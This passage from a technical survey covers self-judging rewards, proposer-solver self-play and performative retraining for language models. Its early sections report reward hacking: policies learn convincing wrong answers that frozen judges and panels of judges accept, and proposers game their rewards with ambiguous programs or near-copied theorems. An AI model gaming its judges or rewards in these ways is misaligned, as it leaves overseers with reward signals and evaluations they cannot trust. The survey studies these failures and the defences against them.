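Zhou separated these by keeping a frozen copy of each original judge and using it to grade wrong answers from before and after training. On 128 test questions, the frozen 4-billion-parameter judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after. The rate rose from 44% to 93% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 60% to 89% for the 14-billion-parameter one. The number of wrong answers barely changed.

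The judge was frozen, so the answers must have changed. The newly accepted errors were shorter on average than the errors the judge had accepted before, with a tidy structure and faulty arithmetic. Other models also accepted more of the 4-billion-parameter model's errors after training. The rate rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge and from 76% to 92% for a judge from Google's Gemma family.

The failure is therefore largely reward hacking of a fixed weakness in the judge, much like the over-optimization of a fixed reward model, so freezing the judge would not have prevented it. Testing whether the judge also drifted would require showing the trained judge the original answers.

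The failure also does not occur in every run. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, approval rose by 0.16 to 0.21 in three of five runs, again without a gain in accuracy, and did not rise in the other two.

### Why a panel of judges falls short

Adding judges from other model families did almost nothing to make up for one judge's weakness in one of Zhou's runs. The panel combined Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges and accepted an answer only when all three did. It accepted 44% of the 4-billion-parameter model's wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards. The strictest judge alone accepted 57%.

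A panel works well when its members make unrelated mistakes, but these judges all respond to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of all wrong answers look clumsy and each of three judges accepts them 20% of the time, while the other half look convincing and each judge accepts them 90% of the time. Each judge then accepts 55% of the wrong answers overall. If their mistakes were unrelated, all three would accept only 17%. But because they all respond to plausibility, all three accept 0.8% of the clumsy answers and 73% of the convincing ones, or 37% overall. If training makes every wrong answer convincing, all three accept 73% of them.

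Zhou proves that the problem affects every voting rule in which an extra approval never turns acceptance into rejection, as long as each judge is more likely to accept a more plausible answer. Requiring unanimity lets fewer errors pass, but it cannot selectively filter out the convincing ones.

Using the panel's verdict as the training reward did not improve accuracy. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%. A larger Qwen judge outside the panel also accepted a larger share of them, 85% instead of 56%.

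### Committing to an answer first

Zhou next told the judge to solve each problem itself before scoring and to reject the model's answer if uncertain. It still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When the judge instead had to write down its own final answer before comparing it with the model's, the rate fell to 1.2%. The judge could see the model's answer in both cases.

If a judge solves each problem independently and accepts only answers that match its own, it will accept a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems, which is about 7% here. The first judge's false-positive rate was 71.9%, so it was not comparing answers with an independent solution, whatever its instructions were. Zhou calls this anchoring, meaning that seeing an answer makes the judge more likely to accept it.

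Hiding the model's answer until the judge had solved the problem worked equally well. The judge then accepted 97% of correct answers and about 1% of wrong ones, both before and after training. When this method supplied the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers in three runs. This reward prevented the false approval, but the model's accuracy stayed flat.

These results depend on a judge that is much better at the problems than the model it grades. Here only the judge could reason before answering. On the programming problems, where both models could reason, committing first reduced the gap for an 8-billion-parameter judge from 0.38 to 0.23. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, it increased the gap from 0.59 to 0.64, because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong.

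If the judge is no better than the policy and solves problems in the same way, rewarding a match amounts to the agreement reward that Hwang and Hwang analysed and can cause the same collapse in training. Having the judge commit to an answer first also limits training to problems whose final answers a program can compare, a restriction that using a judge was meant to remove.

### Where self-judging has worked

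In *Grad2Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained small models on open-ended medical and scientific questions. A frozen copy of the initial policy judged whether an answer met each of several written criteria, and the method divided the resulting reward among the answer's tokens according to their influence on the verdict. The table gives scores for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on two medical test sets, HealthBench and RaR-Medicine, and on ResearchQA, a set of academic questions.

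| Judge during training | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.2 | 27.7 | 41.2 |
| Frozen copy of the policy | 44.5 | 35.5 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.3 | 36.6 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 45.9 | 36.3 | 55.4 |

The model's own judgement worked almost as well as that of a judge twenty times its size. Unlike in Zhou's setup, each question came with criteria that gave the judge outside information about what a good answer should contain, and the final scores came from another language model applying such criteria rather than from an answer key. The convincing errors in Zhou's setup also fooled other models, so these scores could hide the same problem. On GPQA-Diamond, a four-option test with an answer key, a model trained by this method on science questions scored 26.1%, while guessing would give 25%.

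Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *DRACO*. They trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to carry out tasks in simulated apps, such as approving payment requests. The judge wrote criteria for each task and marked every attempt against them. Programs then measured success by checking whether the task was done, and the self-judged training never used their results.

| Reward | Tasks completed |
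|---|---|
| No training | 69.4% |
| Policy judges itself | 81.1% |
| Result of the checking programs | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.4 as judge | 85.3% |

Here self-judging did improve the outcome about as much as training on the checks themselves. The untrained model already completed most tasks, so there were fewer errors to exploit than in Zhou's main setting. The judge was also stricter. It reasoned before each verdict, and a criterion counted as met only if three separate judgements agreed. An attempt also includes the apps' responses, which give the judge evidence that a bare answer to a mathematics problem lacks.

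Gandhi and colleagues still found signs of growing leniency. They had the policy at each stage re-mark attempts from the run judged by GPT-5.4, with a single judgement and no reasoning. Of the criteria that GPT-5.4 had marked as failed, the policy passed 22% in the first quarter of training and 35% in the last. This rise does not establish that the policy became a more lenient judge, because the attempts and criteria also changed during training. GPT-5.4 found fewer failures over the same period, so the remaining ones may have been harder to spot.

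In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics using a separate judge, with about 27 billion parameters, that gives the probability that an answer is correct. They calibrated the judge on 1,024 labelled answers from other models, so that about 80% of the answers scored at 0.8 should be correct, and then froze it. After 100 steps, accuracy on MATH-500 had risen from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for training on the answer key. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout, so there was no sign of reward hacking.

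This judge was fixed and much larger than the policy, so the experiment is weak evidence about a model judging itself. It does bear on Zhou's view that a judge shown an answer, without first committing to its own, has no protection against convincing errors. In a second experiment, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the policy usually failed. Accuracy on the training samples was 0.17, so the gap could have been as large as 0.83. The judge became overconfident, but its average probability was 0.28, a gap of only 0.11. The share of wrong answers that it rated as probably correct stayed at 9% to 10%. Low accuracy therefore doesn't always lead to a large gap, at least over the 50 steps of this single run.

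## A model that writes its own training problems

A model that judges its own answers needs no answer key, but someone still has to supply the problems. In 2025, two systems trained models to write the problems too. In both, a proposer writes problems, a solver tries to solve them, and reinforcement learning trains the two roles together.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used one network for both roles and short Python programs as material. The solver predicts a program's output, finds an input that leads to a given output, or writes a program that fits examples of inputs and outputs. Python checks each answer, so the solver's reward is verified. If the solver succeeds in a share s of its attempts at a problem, the proposer earns

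1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

The proposer gets a reward of 0.75 for a problem that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts. The reward for the same problem falls to 0.25 once the solver gets it right in six of eight, and to zero when the solver never fails. The proposer's reward is therefore self-dependent, and it pushes the proposer towards harder problems as the solver improves. The proposer also affects the solver's reward by choosing its problems. Because the two roles keep adapting to each other, they might also cycle, as players of some games do, but the failures reported so far are collapses and plateaus.

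Absolute Zero used no human-written problem set. It raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score from 23.9% to 39.1% on six mathematics tests and from 56.6% to 61.6% on three coding tests.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to mathematics questions in ordinary language, without any outside check. One copy of a model proposes questions and another copy solves them. The solver answers each question ten times, and p is the share of its answers that match the most common one. The proposer earns 1 − 2|p − ½|, which is highest when half the answers match the most common one, minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch. The solver then trains with a majority-vote reward on the questions where three to seven of the ten answers agreed.

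A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 42.6% to 49.1% on mathematics tests over three rounds, then fell to 46.5% in the fourth. A 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after the first round. The majority answer was correct for 79% of the questions in the first round, and VentureBeat reported that this share declined as the questions became harder. In a comparison in *R-Diverse* (2026), R-Zero's score fell from 49.1% after the third round to 42.9% after the fifth.

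### Seven combinations of filter and reward

Both systems filter the proposer's problems before the solver trains on them. Absolute Zero runs each program twice and discards it if it crashes or the two outputs differ. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Survive or Collapse* that such a filter matters more for stability than the reward does.

They trained Qwen3-4B-Base in both roles on two tasks. In the coding task, the solver predicts what a Python function prints. In the other, it evaluates expressions in a mini-language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables, where every valid expression has exactly one value. The model had never seen this language before.

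The solver earned either a verified reward or an agreement reward, the share of the 16 answers in its group that matched its own. The proposer earned 1 minus the solver's success rate, measured against either the true output or the output that the proposer itself had claimed. Pu and colleagues ran seven of the eight possible combinations, with these final accuracies:

| Filter | Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward | Coding | Mini-language |
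|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Strict | true output | verified | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Strict | true output | agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Strict | claimed output | agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| None | true output | verified | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| None | claimed output | verified | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| None | true output | agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| None | claimed output | agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

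With the filter, all three coding runs succeeded, even the one in which neither reward used true outputs. That run still had an outside check, because the filter ran the programs. Without the filter, all four coding runs ended below 1%, far worse than the untrained model.

### How bad problems do their damage

The coding runs without a filter failed in two ways. In runs where the solver earned a verified reward, the problems became useless. Some Python programs print a set of words in an order that changes from run to run, and the output of others depends on how the computer displays decimals. A solver can rarely predict such output, so its success rate stays low and the proposer earns nearly the full reward. These programs filled the training pool, and the solver's reward no longer depended much on how well it reasoned.

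When the solver was rewarded for agreement among its answers, they converged on the same errors. Within about 200 steps, its reward exceeded its accuracy by almost 1, so nearly all the answers in each group agreed and were wrong.

Under an agreement reward, bad problems can earn more than good ones. Suppose that on a clean program the solver gives the right answer 60% of the time and four different wrong answers 10% of the time each. Two random samples then agree with a probability of 0.6² + 4 × 0.1², or 0.40. An ambiguous program has no single right answer to draw the solver away from a stock answer. If the solver gives its stock answer 95% of the time, two samples agree with a probability of at least 0.95², or about 0.90. Pu and colleagues observed this higher reward for bad problems once the solver had converged on a wrong consensus.

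### When true answers speed up the collapse

Without a filter, the agreement-rewarded solver collapsed in fewer steps when the proposer's reward used true outputs than when it used claimed ones. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox and explain that access to true outputs leads the proposer to write cleaner programs, on which the solver's answers converge faster.

This effect and the higher reward for ambiguous programs may occur at different stages of training, which would explain why they seem to contradict each other. Early in training, the solver's answers to an ambiguous program are probably spread out, while it more often clearly favours one answer to a clean program. In Ding's two-answer model, an answer with a probability of 0.55 gets an average push of 0.025, and one with a probability of 0.70 gets 0.084. Clean programs would then teach the solver to give consistent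 answers sooner, and once it had learned to, consistency would be easiest to reach on ambiguous programs. Pu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The evidence for the paradox is also weak, because it comes from one pair of coding runs that both ended near zero. On the mini-language, the run with the better-informed proposer ended higher, at 0.38 compared with 0.18.

### Does the filter matter more than the reward?

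Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict filter is enough for stability with any reward they tested, and that no reward is enough without one. The second claim holds only for the coding task. On the mini-language, both solvers with a verified reward stayed near the untrained model's 0.53 without a filter, and only the agreement-rewarded solvers collapsed. They acknowledge this when discussing the results, and explain that the mini-language cannot produce ambiguous problems, so there are none for a filter to remove.

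The filter may still help on the mini-language, since the three filtered runs scored between 0.60 and 0.63. But the test had only 150 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 0.04 and these gains could be partly chance. The falls to 0.38 and 0.18 are too large to be explained by chance.

The first half of the claim is also too broad. The competition problems in DAPO are human-written and have known answers, so a filter for ambiguous problems would have removed few of them. Yet the majority-vote model that Shafayat and colleagues trained on them ended up answering 1 to every problem. The filtered runs on Python programs, which lasted at most 700 steps, therefore do not establish that a filter makes an agreement reward safe elsewhere.

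If the environment can produce problems without a definite answer, the designer needs to filter them out, because even a verified reward is uninformative for them. If every problem has one answer, the reward determines whether the solver learns that answer or merely a shared one. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, finds more generally that self-improvement is strongest where the outside check is strongest.

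### A filter that leaks

Pu and colleagues next let the coding filter admit each failing program with a fixed probability, called the leak rate. Neither role's reward used true outputs. The researchers tried seven leak rates from 0 to 100% and found two thresholds.

The first was at a leak rate of about 5%, where the difference between the solver's reward and its accuracy on the training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Its accuracy on separate test problems of the same kind hardly changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. The second was between 20% and 40%, where test accuracy fell from 0.651 to 0.004. This collapse didn't show up in a broader average over several coding tests, which was 0.329 at a leak rate of 40%, slightly above its starting value of 0.313.

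The leak rate understates how many bad problems reach the solver. If a share f of the proposer's programs fails the check and the leak rate is L, the share of bad problems among those admitted is

f·L / (1 − f + f·L)

If the filter lets through 5% of bad problems, they make up about 5% of admitted problems when half of all proposals are bad, but 31% when nine in ten are. A proposer that learns to write more bad problems therefore gets more of them through the same filter. Pu and colleagues attribute the early collapse to this kind of feedback.

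Another run used a strict filter for 150 steps, followed by a leak rate of 5%. By step 500, its accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 when the filter stayed strict. This is hard to reconcile with the run that leaked 5% from the start and ended at 0.668. There were no repeated runs, so chance could explain the difference.

Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's problems passed the strict filter and entered the pool. The solver learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly from old problems, and stopped improving after about 440. The shortage came mainly from how hard it was to write problems that suited the solver, so loosening the filter did not help.

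### Disagreement is a poor test of a question

R-Zero has no program to run, so it filters questions by how much the solver's answers agree. Huang and colleagues expected the filter to remove ambiguous questions too, because the solver's answers to them often disagree. Without the filter, the 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics average fell from 49.1% to 47.4%. Its general reasoning average fell from 31.2% to 26.7%, just above the untrained model's 26.3%.

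In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, assess 200 questions from each round. The share judged well posed fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Among the fifth-round questions that passed the filter, the share was only 27.6%, probably because the filter also rejects questions on which more than seven of ten answers agree, and many of those are sound questions that the solver finds easy. The filter may still have helped in the earlier experiment by selecting for difficulty.

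To measure the harm, Li and colleagues trained the same model on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions, one with 507 faulty questions and one with those questions repaired. The final mathematics average was 46.5% with the faulty questions and 49.9% with the repaired ones.

The questions had also become repetitive. Three types made up 59.5% of a sample from the fifth round. R-Zero's repetition penalty compares wording, so it split the most common type into 22 groups and penalised each only lightly.

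Li and colleagues' own system, R-Quest, trains the solver to mark faulty questions as invalid. The proposer loses reward when more than half of the solver's nine responses mark a question invalid. A frozen copy of the original model also compares each question with eight others and rejects it if any of them is the same type. A question has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of passing this check if 10% of the batch shares its type, but only a 6% chance if 30% does.

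After ten rounds, R-Quest scored 5.75 points above the untrained model in mathematics, while R-Zero scored 11.57 points below it. R-Quest still trains the solver on majority votes, so this is good evidence that better questions can delay or prevent the decline. But some of the stability may come from outside information, because the solver first learned from questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had labelled, many with reference answers, and a tenth of its later training data came from the same set.

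### A solver that is too consistent

Even with perfect checking, the proposer can run out of useful problems to write. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) found that entropy falls during Absolute Zero training, but falls more slowly if the proposer is not trained. The proposer's outputs stayed more varied than the solver's. They also tried a reward like R-Zero's, which is highest when the solver succeeds half the time, but it did not slow the fall in entropy and lowered final accuracy by 2%.

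*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows how low entropy in the solver can deprive the proposer of reward. Suppose the solver makes eight attempts at each problem. If each attempt has a 0.5 probability of success, all eight have the same result less than 1% of the time. If the solver is nearly deterministic and each attempt has a 0.99 probability of success, all eight succeed 92% of the time, so the proposer usually earns nothing, even if the problem was worth setting.

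Bailey and colleagues trained models to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. When they trained the solver with CISPO, which, like GRPO, compares answers within a group, the solver's entropy collapsed. Its success rates clustered at 0 and 1, and the proposer stopped learning. The system then did no better than CISPO without a proposer. They replaced CISPO with a rule that reinforces correct proofs only on problems the solver proves in at most half of its attempts. Entropy stayed stable, and the proposer learned to write problems with a range of success rates.

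### Hard problems that teach little

The Self-Guided Self-Play system starts from 3,323 target theorems. For each unsolved theorem, the proposer writes an easier related one. A third role, the Guide, scores the new theorem for relevance and clarity, and the proposer's reward is this score multiplied by a reward for difficulty. The Guide is a copy of the original model that gets some initial training in the output format and then stays fixed.

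Without the Guide, the proposer eventually wrote convoluted theorems that joined many alternatives with "or". These made up more than 80% of its output, compared with less than 10% among the targets. The solver proved many of them, but they did little to help it solve the targets. From a curve fitted to the results, the researchers estimated that the system would eventually solve 67.1% of the targets with the Guide and 65.5% without it. The difference is modest, since such estimates varied by 1.1% when the researchers left out some of the data.

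The link to the targets mattered more. When the proposer saw no target theorems and had no Guide, the system did no better on the targets than ordinary reinforcement learning. The full system's estimated ceiling was 7% higher than that of ordinary reinforcement learning. After 6.3 million attempts, its 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more targets than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family did with four attempts at each. The smaller model used much more computation on these theorems, so the comparison does not show that it is better at proving theorems in general.

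### Paying the proposer for what the solver learns

*CompassPlay* (2026) replaces the reward for difficulty with an estimate of how much a problem would help the solver. Let g be the gradient of the solver's loss on a correct solution to the new problem, and g_ref the gradient of its loss on a set of reference solutions. A small training step of size η on the new problem changes the parameters by −η·g. To a first approximation, this lowers the reference loss by

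η · (g · g_ref)

where the dot in brackets is the inner product. The proposer earns the cosine between g and g_ref, which leaves out their lengths, so a problem earns more for pointing the solver in a useful direction and not merely for producing a large gradient.

The researchers compared this reward with Absolute Zero's on the same 7-billion-parameter coding model. Solutions to 32 mathematics problems served as the reference, and the proposer never saw them. The table gives average accuracy late in training, in per cent. The run with an untrained proposer role used one random seed, and the other two methods used three.

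| Proposer's reward | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| None (only the solver role trains) | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Difficulty | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| Estimated benefit | 58.4 | 50.4 |

In mathematics, rewarding difficulty was no better than leaving the proposer role untrained. Rewarding estimated benefit scored 2.65 points higher than rewarding difficulty, though its results varied by about 2.9 points between seeds. It also took more computation per step. In coding, the two methods scored about the same after 60 GPU-hours (57.2% and 57.4%), and the benefit reward was one point ahead after 69.

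An earlier method, SOAR, measures the benefit directly by training a copy of the solver on each group of problems and then testing that copy. In the same study, a version of SOAR used 109 GPU-hours for 20 steps and ended with lower accuracy than CompassPlay, which used 95 GPU-hours for 200 steps.

The new reward also gave the proposer a new way to cheat. In a Lean experiment, the proposer saw a theorem in its prompt, and the reference was the solver's proof of that theorem. Copying the theorem gave a nearly perfect match, and by the 75th round 96% of the eligible problems were near-copies. Multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the wording differed from the original cut that share to below 0.5%. With that change, the system solved as many targets in 93 rounds as it did in 150 with the difficulty reward, and used 40% fewer GPU-hours. By round 150 the lead was small, at 2,031 targets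 to 2,010, and each method was run once.

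## Environments that change after each policy is deployed

In the cases so far, the training algorithm computed the reward from the model's own outputs. A deployed policy can also change the environment that determines its reward, as a bank's interest rates change how many borrowers default. Designers usually respond by collecting new data and retraining, but deploying the new policy changes the environment again. Perdomo and colleagues worked out when this cycle settles for predictive models, and Mandal and colleagues extended the theory to reinforcement learning.

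### Deploy, measure, retrain

A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. In each round of retraining, the designers deploy the current model, collect data from D(θ), and choose the parameters with the lowest average loss on those data. They treat the distribution as fixed, although deploying the new model will change it.

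In the simplest example, the model predicts one number. Suppose a traffic service forecasts the delay on a road. Without a forecast the delay is μ minutes, and a forecast of θ minutes changes it to μ + εθ. Under squared loss, the best forecast for a fixed set of data is their mean, so retraining gives

θ(t+1) = μ + εθ(t)

A negative ε means that a forecast of long delays keeps drivers away. A positive ε would fit a video platform that shows a video more prominently when it predicts a long watch time. The table uses μ = 10 and a first prediction of 0.

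| ε | First predictions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | settles at 20 |
| −0.9 | 0, 10, 1, 9.1, 1.81 | swings, then settles near 5.3 |
| 1.2 | 0, 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 | runs away |

This is the linear loop from the first section, with slope ε and a fixed point at μ/(1 − ε). The prediction comes within 0.1 of the fixed point after 8 rounds when ε = 0.5, and after 38 rounds when ε = −0.9. When ε = 1.2, the fixed point is −50 and each round moves the prediction further from it.

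### The condition for settling

For models with many parameters, the answer depends on three quantities. The sensitivity, ε, measures how strongly the data respond to the model. If the parameters of two models are a distance d apart, then turning one model's data into the other's requires moving the data points by at most εd on average. The strong convexity of the loss, written m here, is a minimum curvature: in every direction of parameter space, the loss curves upwards at least as much as a parabola with second derivative m. The smoothness, L, limits how much the gradient of the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

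ε < m/L

To see why, take two deployed models at distance d. Their data differ by at most εd on average, so the gradients of their average losses differ by at most Lεd. Because the loss's curvature is at least m, this difference can move its minimum by at most Lεd/m. Each round therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εL/m. If this factor is below 1, every starting point leads to the same model. In the traffic example, m and L are both 2, so the threshold for ε is 1. The sensitivity ε ignores the direction of the response, so it is 0.9 when the coefficient is −0.9.

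Repeated retraining can fail to converge if the loss has no minimum curvature, even when the outcome responds only weakly to the deployed model. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a loss y·θ, with θ between −1 and 1, where the outcome y is ε times the deployed θ. If the deployed θ is slightly above zero, y is positive and the loss is lowest at θ = −1. Deploying θ = −1 makes y negative, so the loss is then lowest at θ = 1. The model keeps alternating between −1 and 1, however small the positive value of ε.

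A simulation of credit scoring used data on 18,357 people. The simulated applicants adjusted 3 of their 10 recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk of default. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the applicants responded weakly but did not settle when they responded strongly. A version that took only one gradient step per deployment also settled for weak responses, although none of the tested strengths met its theoretical condition for settling. A system that violates these theoretical conditions may therefore still settle.

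The theory of performative prediction assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2025) describes extensions in which the population's reaction builds up over time or depends on how much people trust the predictions.

### From predictions to policies

In performative reinforcement learning, the deployed policy affects both the rewards and the transitions, which are the probabilities of moving from one situation, or state, to the next. For example, a fleet of careful cars changes both the reward for careful driving and what happens next on the road.

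Repeated retraining works much as before. The learner deploys a policy, measures the resulting rewards and transitions, and computes the policy that would be best if they stayed fixed. But the total reward, Σ r(s,a)·d(s,a), is linear in the visit frequencies d, so, like the loss y·θ, it has no curvature.

Suppose a navigation service sends a share q of its drivers along road A and the rest along road B. Because of crowding, road A is worth 1 − q to a driver and road B is worth q. If q is 0.6, road B is better, so retraining sends everyone to B. Now A is better, so the next round sends everyone to A, and the service alternates between the two roads indefinitely. Retraining never reaches the even split, which is stable.

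Mandal and colleagues add curvature by subtracting a penalty, (λ/2)·Σ d(s,a)², from the total reward. This regularization makes it costly to concentrate on a few states and actions. On the two roads, retraining then gives

q(t+1) = ½ − (q(t) − ½)/λ

with q kept between 0 and 1. The slope is −1/λ, so the loop settles if λ is above 1. With λ = 2, a share of 0.9 goes to 0.3, 0.6, 0.45 and 0.525. With λ = 0.5, a share of 0.6 goes to 0.3, 0.9, 0 and 1, and then keeps alternating between 0 and 1.

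For the general case, they prove that retraining converges if

λ > 12·S^(3/2)·(2ε_r + 5S·ε_p)/(1 − γ)⁴

Here S is the number of states, and ε_r and ε_p are the sensitivities of the rewards and transitions. With discount factor γ, a reward k steps ahead counts γ^k times as much as an immediate one.

The required penalty can be very large. With ten states, γ = 0.9, ε_r = 0.01 and transitions that never change, λ must exceed about 76,000. If each reward is at most 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10, so a penalty this large would leave the rewards with almost no influence on the policy. The theorem proves that a strong enough penalty always works, but it helps little in choosing λ.

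### The grid-world experiments

Mandal and colleagues tested much weaker penalties in a simulated grid world. Several agents share control of one figure that has to reach a goal cell. The first agent, the learner, chooses a direction. The others can vote to overrule it, but each agent that intervenes loses 0.05 in reward. Entering a cell lowers the reward by 0.01 or 0.02 for most cells and by 0.5 for dangerous ones.

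After each deployment, the other agents adapted to the learner's new policy. Each had a slightly different map, so they sometimes disagreed with the learner about the best route. A sharpness parameter set how abruptly these agents switched between intervening and not intervening as the estimated benefits changed. The discount factor was 0.9, and each run lasted 1,000 rounds.

With λ = 1, retraining did not settle when the sharpness was 200. At a sharpness of 10, it settled only if λ was large enough, and it settled faster as λ increased. The researchers also tried taking one gradient step per round instead of computing the best policy. This version settled only for step sizes up to roughly 1/λ, and it settled fastest near that value.

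In a further test, the learner had to estimate the environment from a limited number of attempts. With more attempts per round, the policy stayed closer to the stable one, but sampling noise kept it moving. These results agree with the theory about what helps or hinders policies from settling, and they show that moderate penalties can be enough. However, the experiments tested only whether policies settled and did not compare them with the best policy available.

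### Stable policies and best policies

The performatively optimal policy is the one that earns the most after the environment has reacted to it. A performatively stable policy, which is best only in the environment it produces, can earn less. (It resembles the ratifiable policy of decision theory, a subject of the next section.)

An example from Perdomo and colleagues, with numbers filled in, shows how a stable model can differ from an optimal one. A model predicts the probability of an event, and the event becomes more likely when the model assigns it a higher probability. For one group of people, the model predicts 0.5 + θ and the true probability is 0.7 + 0.25θ. For a second, equally large group, the predicted and true probabilities are 1 minus these values. The stable model has θ = 0.27 and predicts 77% for the first group, where the event happens 77% of the time. The optimal model has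 θ = 0.4 and predicts 90% for the same group, where the event then happens 80% of the time.

The optimal model estimates the probability less accurately, but its average squared error is lower (0.170 against 0.179) because its exaggerated predictions make the outcomes more one-sided and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. A performative optimum is therefore best only by the designer's own measure, and the people being steered may not consider it best.

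Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and optimal parameters differ by at most 2Kε/m, where K is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the data move. This bound allows a large gap when the environment responds strongly. The gap was small in the two-action example from the first section, but a small change to the rewards makes it much larger. If action a earns q, the probability of choosing a, and action b earns q + 0.1, then b always earns more. Retraining therefore moves to q = 0 at once and stays there, earning 0.1, while always choosing a would earn 1.

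Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a designer can easily check whether a deployed model is stable by retraining and seeing whether the result improves on it. But data collected under the deployed model generally cannot be used to tell how a different model would do once people had reacted to it.

### A method that aims for the optimum

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, therefore try out small changes in the environment itself. Their method deploys two policies that differ from the current one by a small amount δ in opposite directions, u and −u. It measures the value V that each policy earns in the environment it produces, and estimates the slope in direction u as

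[V(π + δu) − V(π − δu)] / (2δ)

Averaging over many random directions estimates the full gradient, including the policy's effect on the rewards and transitions, which ordinary training leaves out. In the example where the stable policy earns a reward of 0.1, the average reward is 0.1 + 0.9q. A trial at q = 0.51 earns 0.559 and one at q = 0.49 earns 0.541, so the estimated slope is 0.9 and the policy moves towards a. Retraining moves the policy towards b because it compares the two actions in a fixed environment.

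After each estimate, the method finds the action with the largest gradient component in each state and shifts the policy slightly towards it, while keeping every action's probability above a minimum. Chen and Huang prove that the method can get as close as desired to the optimum, and that the number of policy evaluations needed to reach an error of x grows roughly as 1/x⁴. Halving the error therefore takes about 16 times as many evaluations. Each evaluation requires deploying a slightly different policy and waiting for the environment to react, which is quick in a simulation but slow and possibly risky with real drivers or borrowers.

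The proof requires the environment to respond smoothly to the deployed policy, and the entropy bonus added to the reward must be strong enough to outweigh that response. The method finds the optimum for the reward plus this bonus, which may differ from the optimum for the reward alone. In a simulation, the method earned more than repeated retraining, whether or not the bonus was counted.

### Strong feedback and a stable signal

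The condition ε < m/L covers only environments that respond weakly, but on many platforms the model's influence is large. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that outcomes also contain a part that the model does not influence, such as the quality of a video. Let s be this stable part, b the strength of the feedback and f the model's prediction. The average outcome is then s + b·f. If training adds a penalty δ·f² for large predictions, each round gives

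f(t+1) = (s + b·f(t))/(1 + δ)

The slope is b/(1 + δ), so a large enough δ makes the loop settle however strong the feedback is. In the first example of this section, a coefficient of 1.2 made the prediction diverge. With the same coefficient and δ = 1, it settles at 12.5.

The penalty also makes the predictions too small, but their ranking can still be right. Suppose quality alone would give video A 2 minutes of watch time and video B 1 minute, and each predicted minute adds 3 more because the platform promotes the video. If δ is 5 and the first model predicts 0 minutes for A and 6 for B, the predictions after five rounds are 0.65 and 0.51, so A has overtaken B. They eventually settle at 0.67 and 0.33. People then watch A for 4 minutes, six times as long as predicted. Hardt likewise says that retraining recovers the direction of the stable signal but not its size.

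When only the ranking matters, the designer can instead rescale all predictions to the same overall size after each round. Hardt proves that this works for positive feedback of any strength, from any starting point except one exactly opposite to the stable signal. In his example, clicks depend 90% on how the platform ranks an item and 10% on the item's quality. The feedback is 0.9, which is below 1, so the simple update needs no penalty. Under that update, the initial model's influence shrinks by 10% per round and takes 22 rounds to fall to a tenth of its original size.

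The ranking by quality depends on equal feedback for all items. Hardt also derives the fixed point for feedback that varies between items, s/(1 + δ − b). Such variation can reverse the order. If the feedback is 1 for video A and 4 for video B, the predictions settle at 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B, even though A is better. A platform that promotes some kinds of video more effectively than others could settle on the wrong ranking.

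Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models trained on a mixture of human text and text written by earlier models. If each new training set is 10% human text and 90% text from the latest model, the difference between the model's distribution and the human distribution shrinks by 10% per round. If the developers also keep all the old data, the difference shrinks only as t^(−0.1), where t is the number of rounds, so each halving multiplies the total number of rounds needed by about a thousand. Both results assume unlimited data. With no human text, the model in this theory stays the same, so the theory does not account for the loss of rare words and facts that can come from training on finite samples.

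### Mixtures of policies

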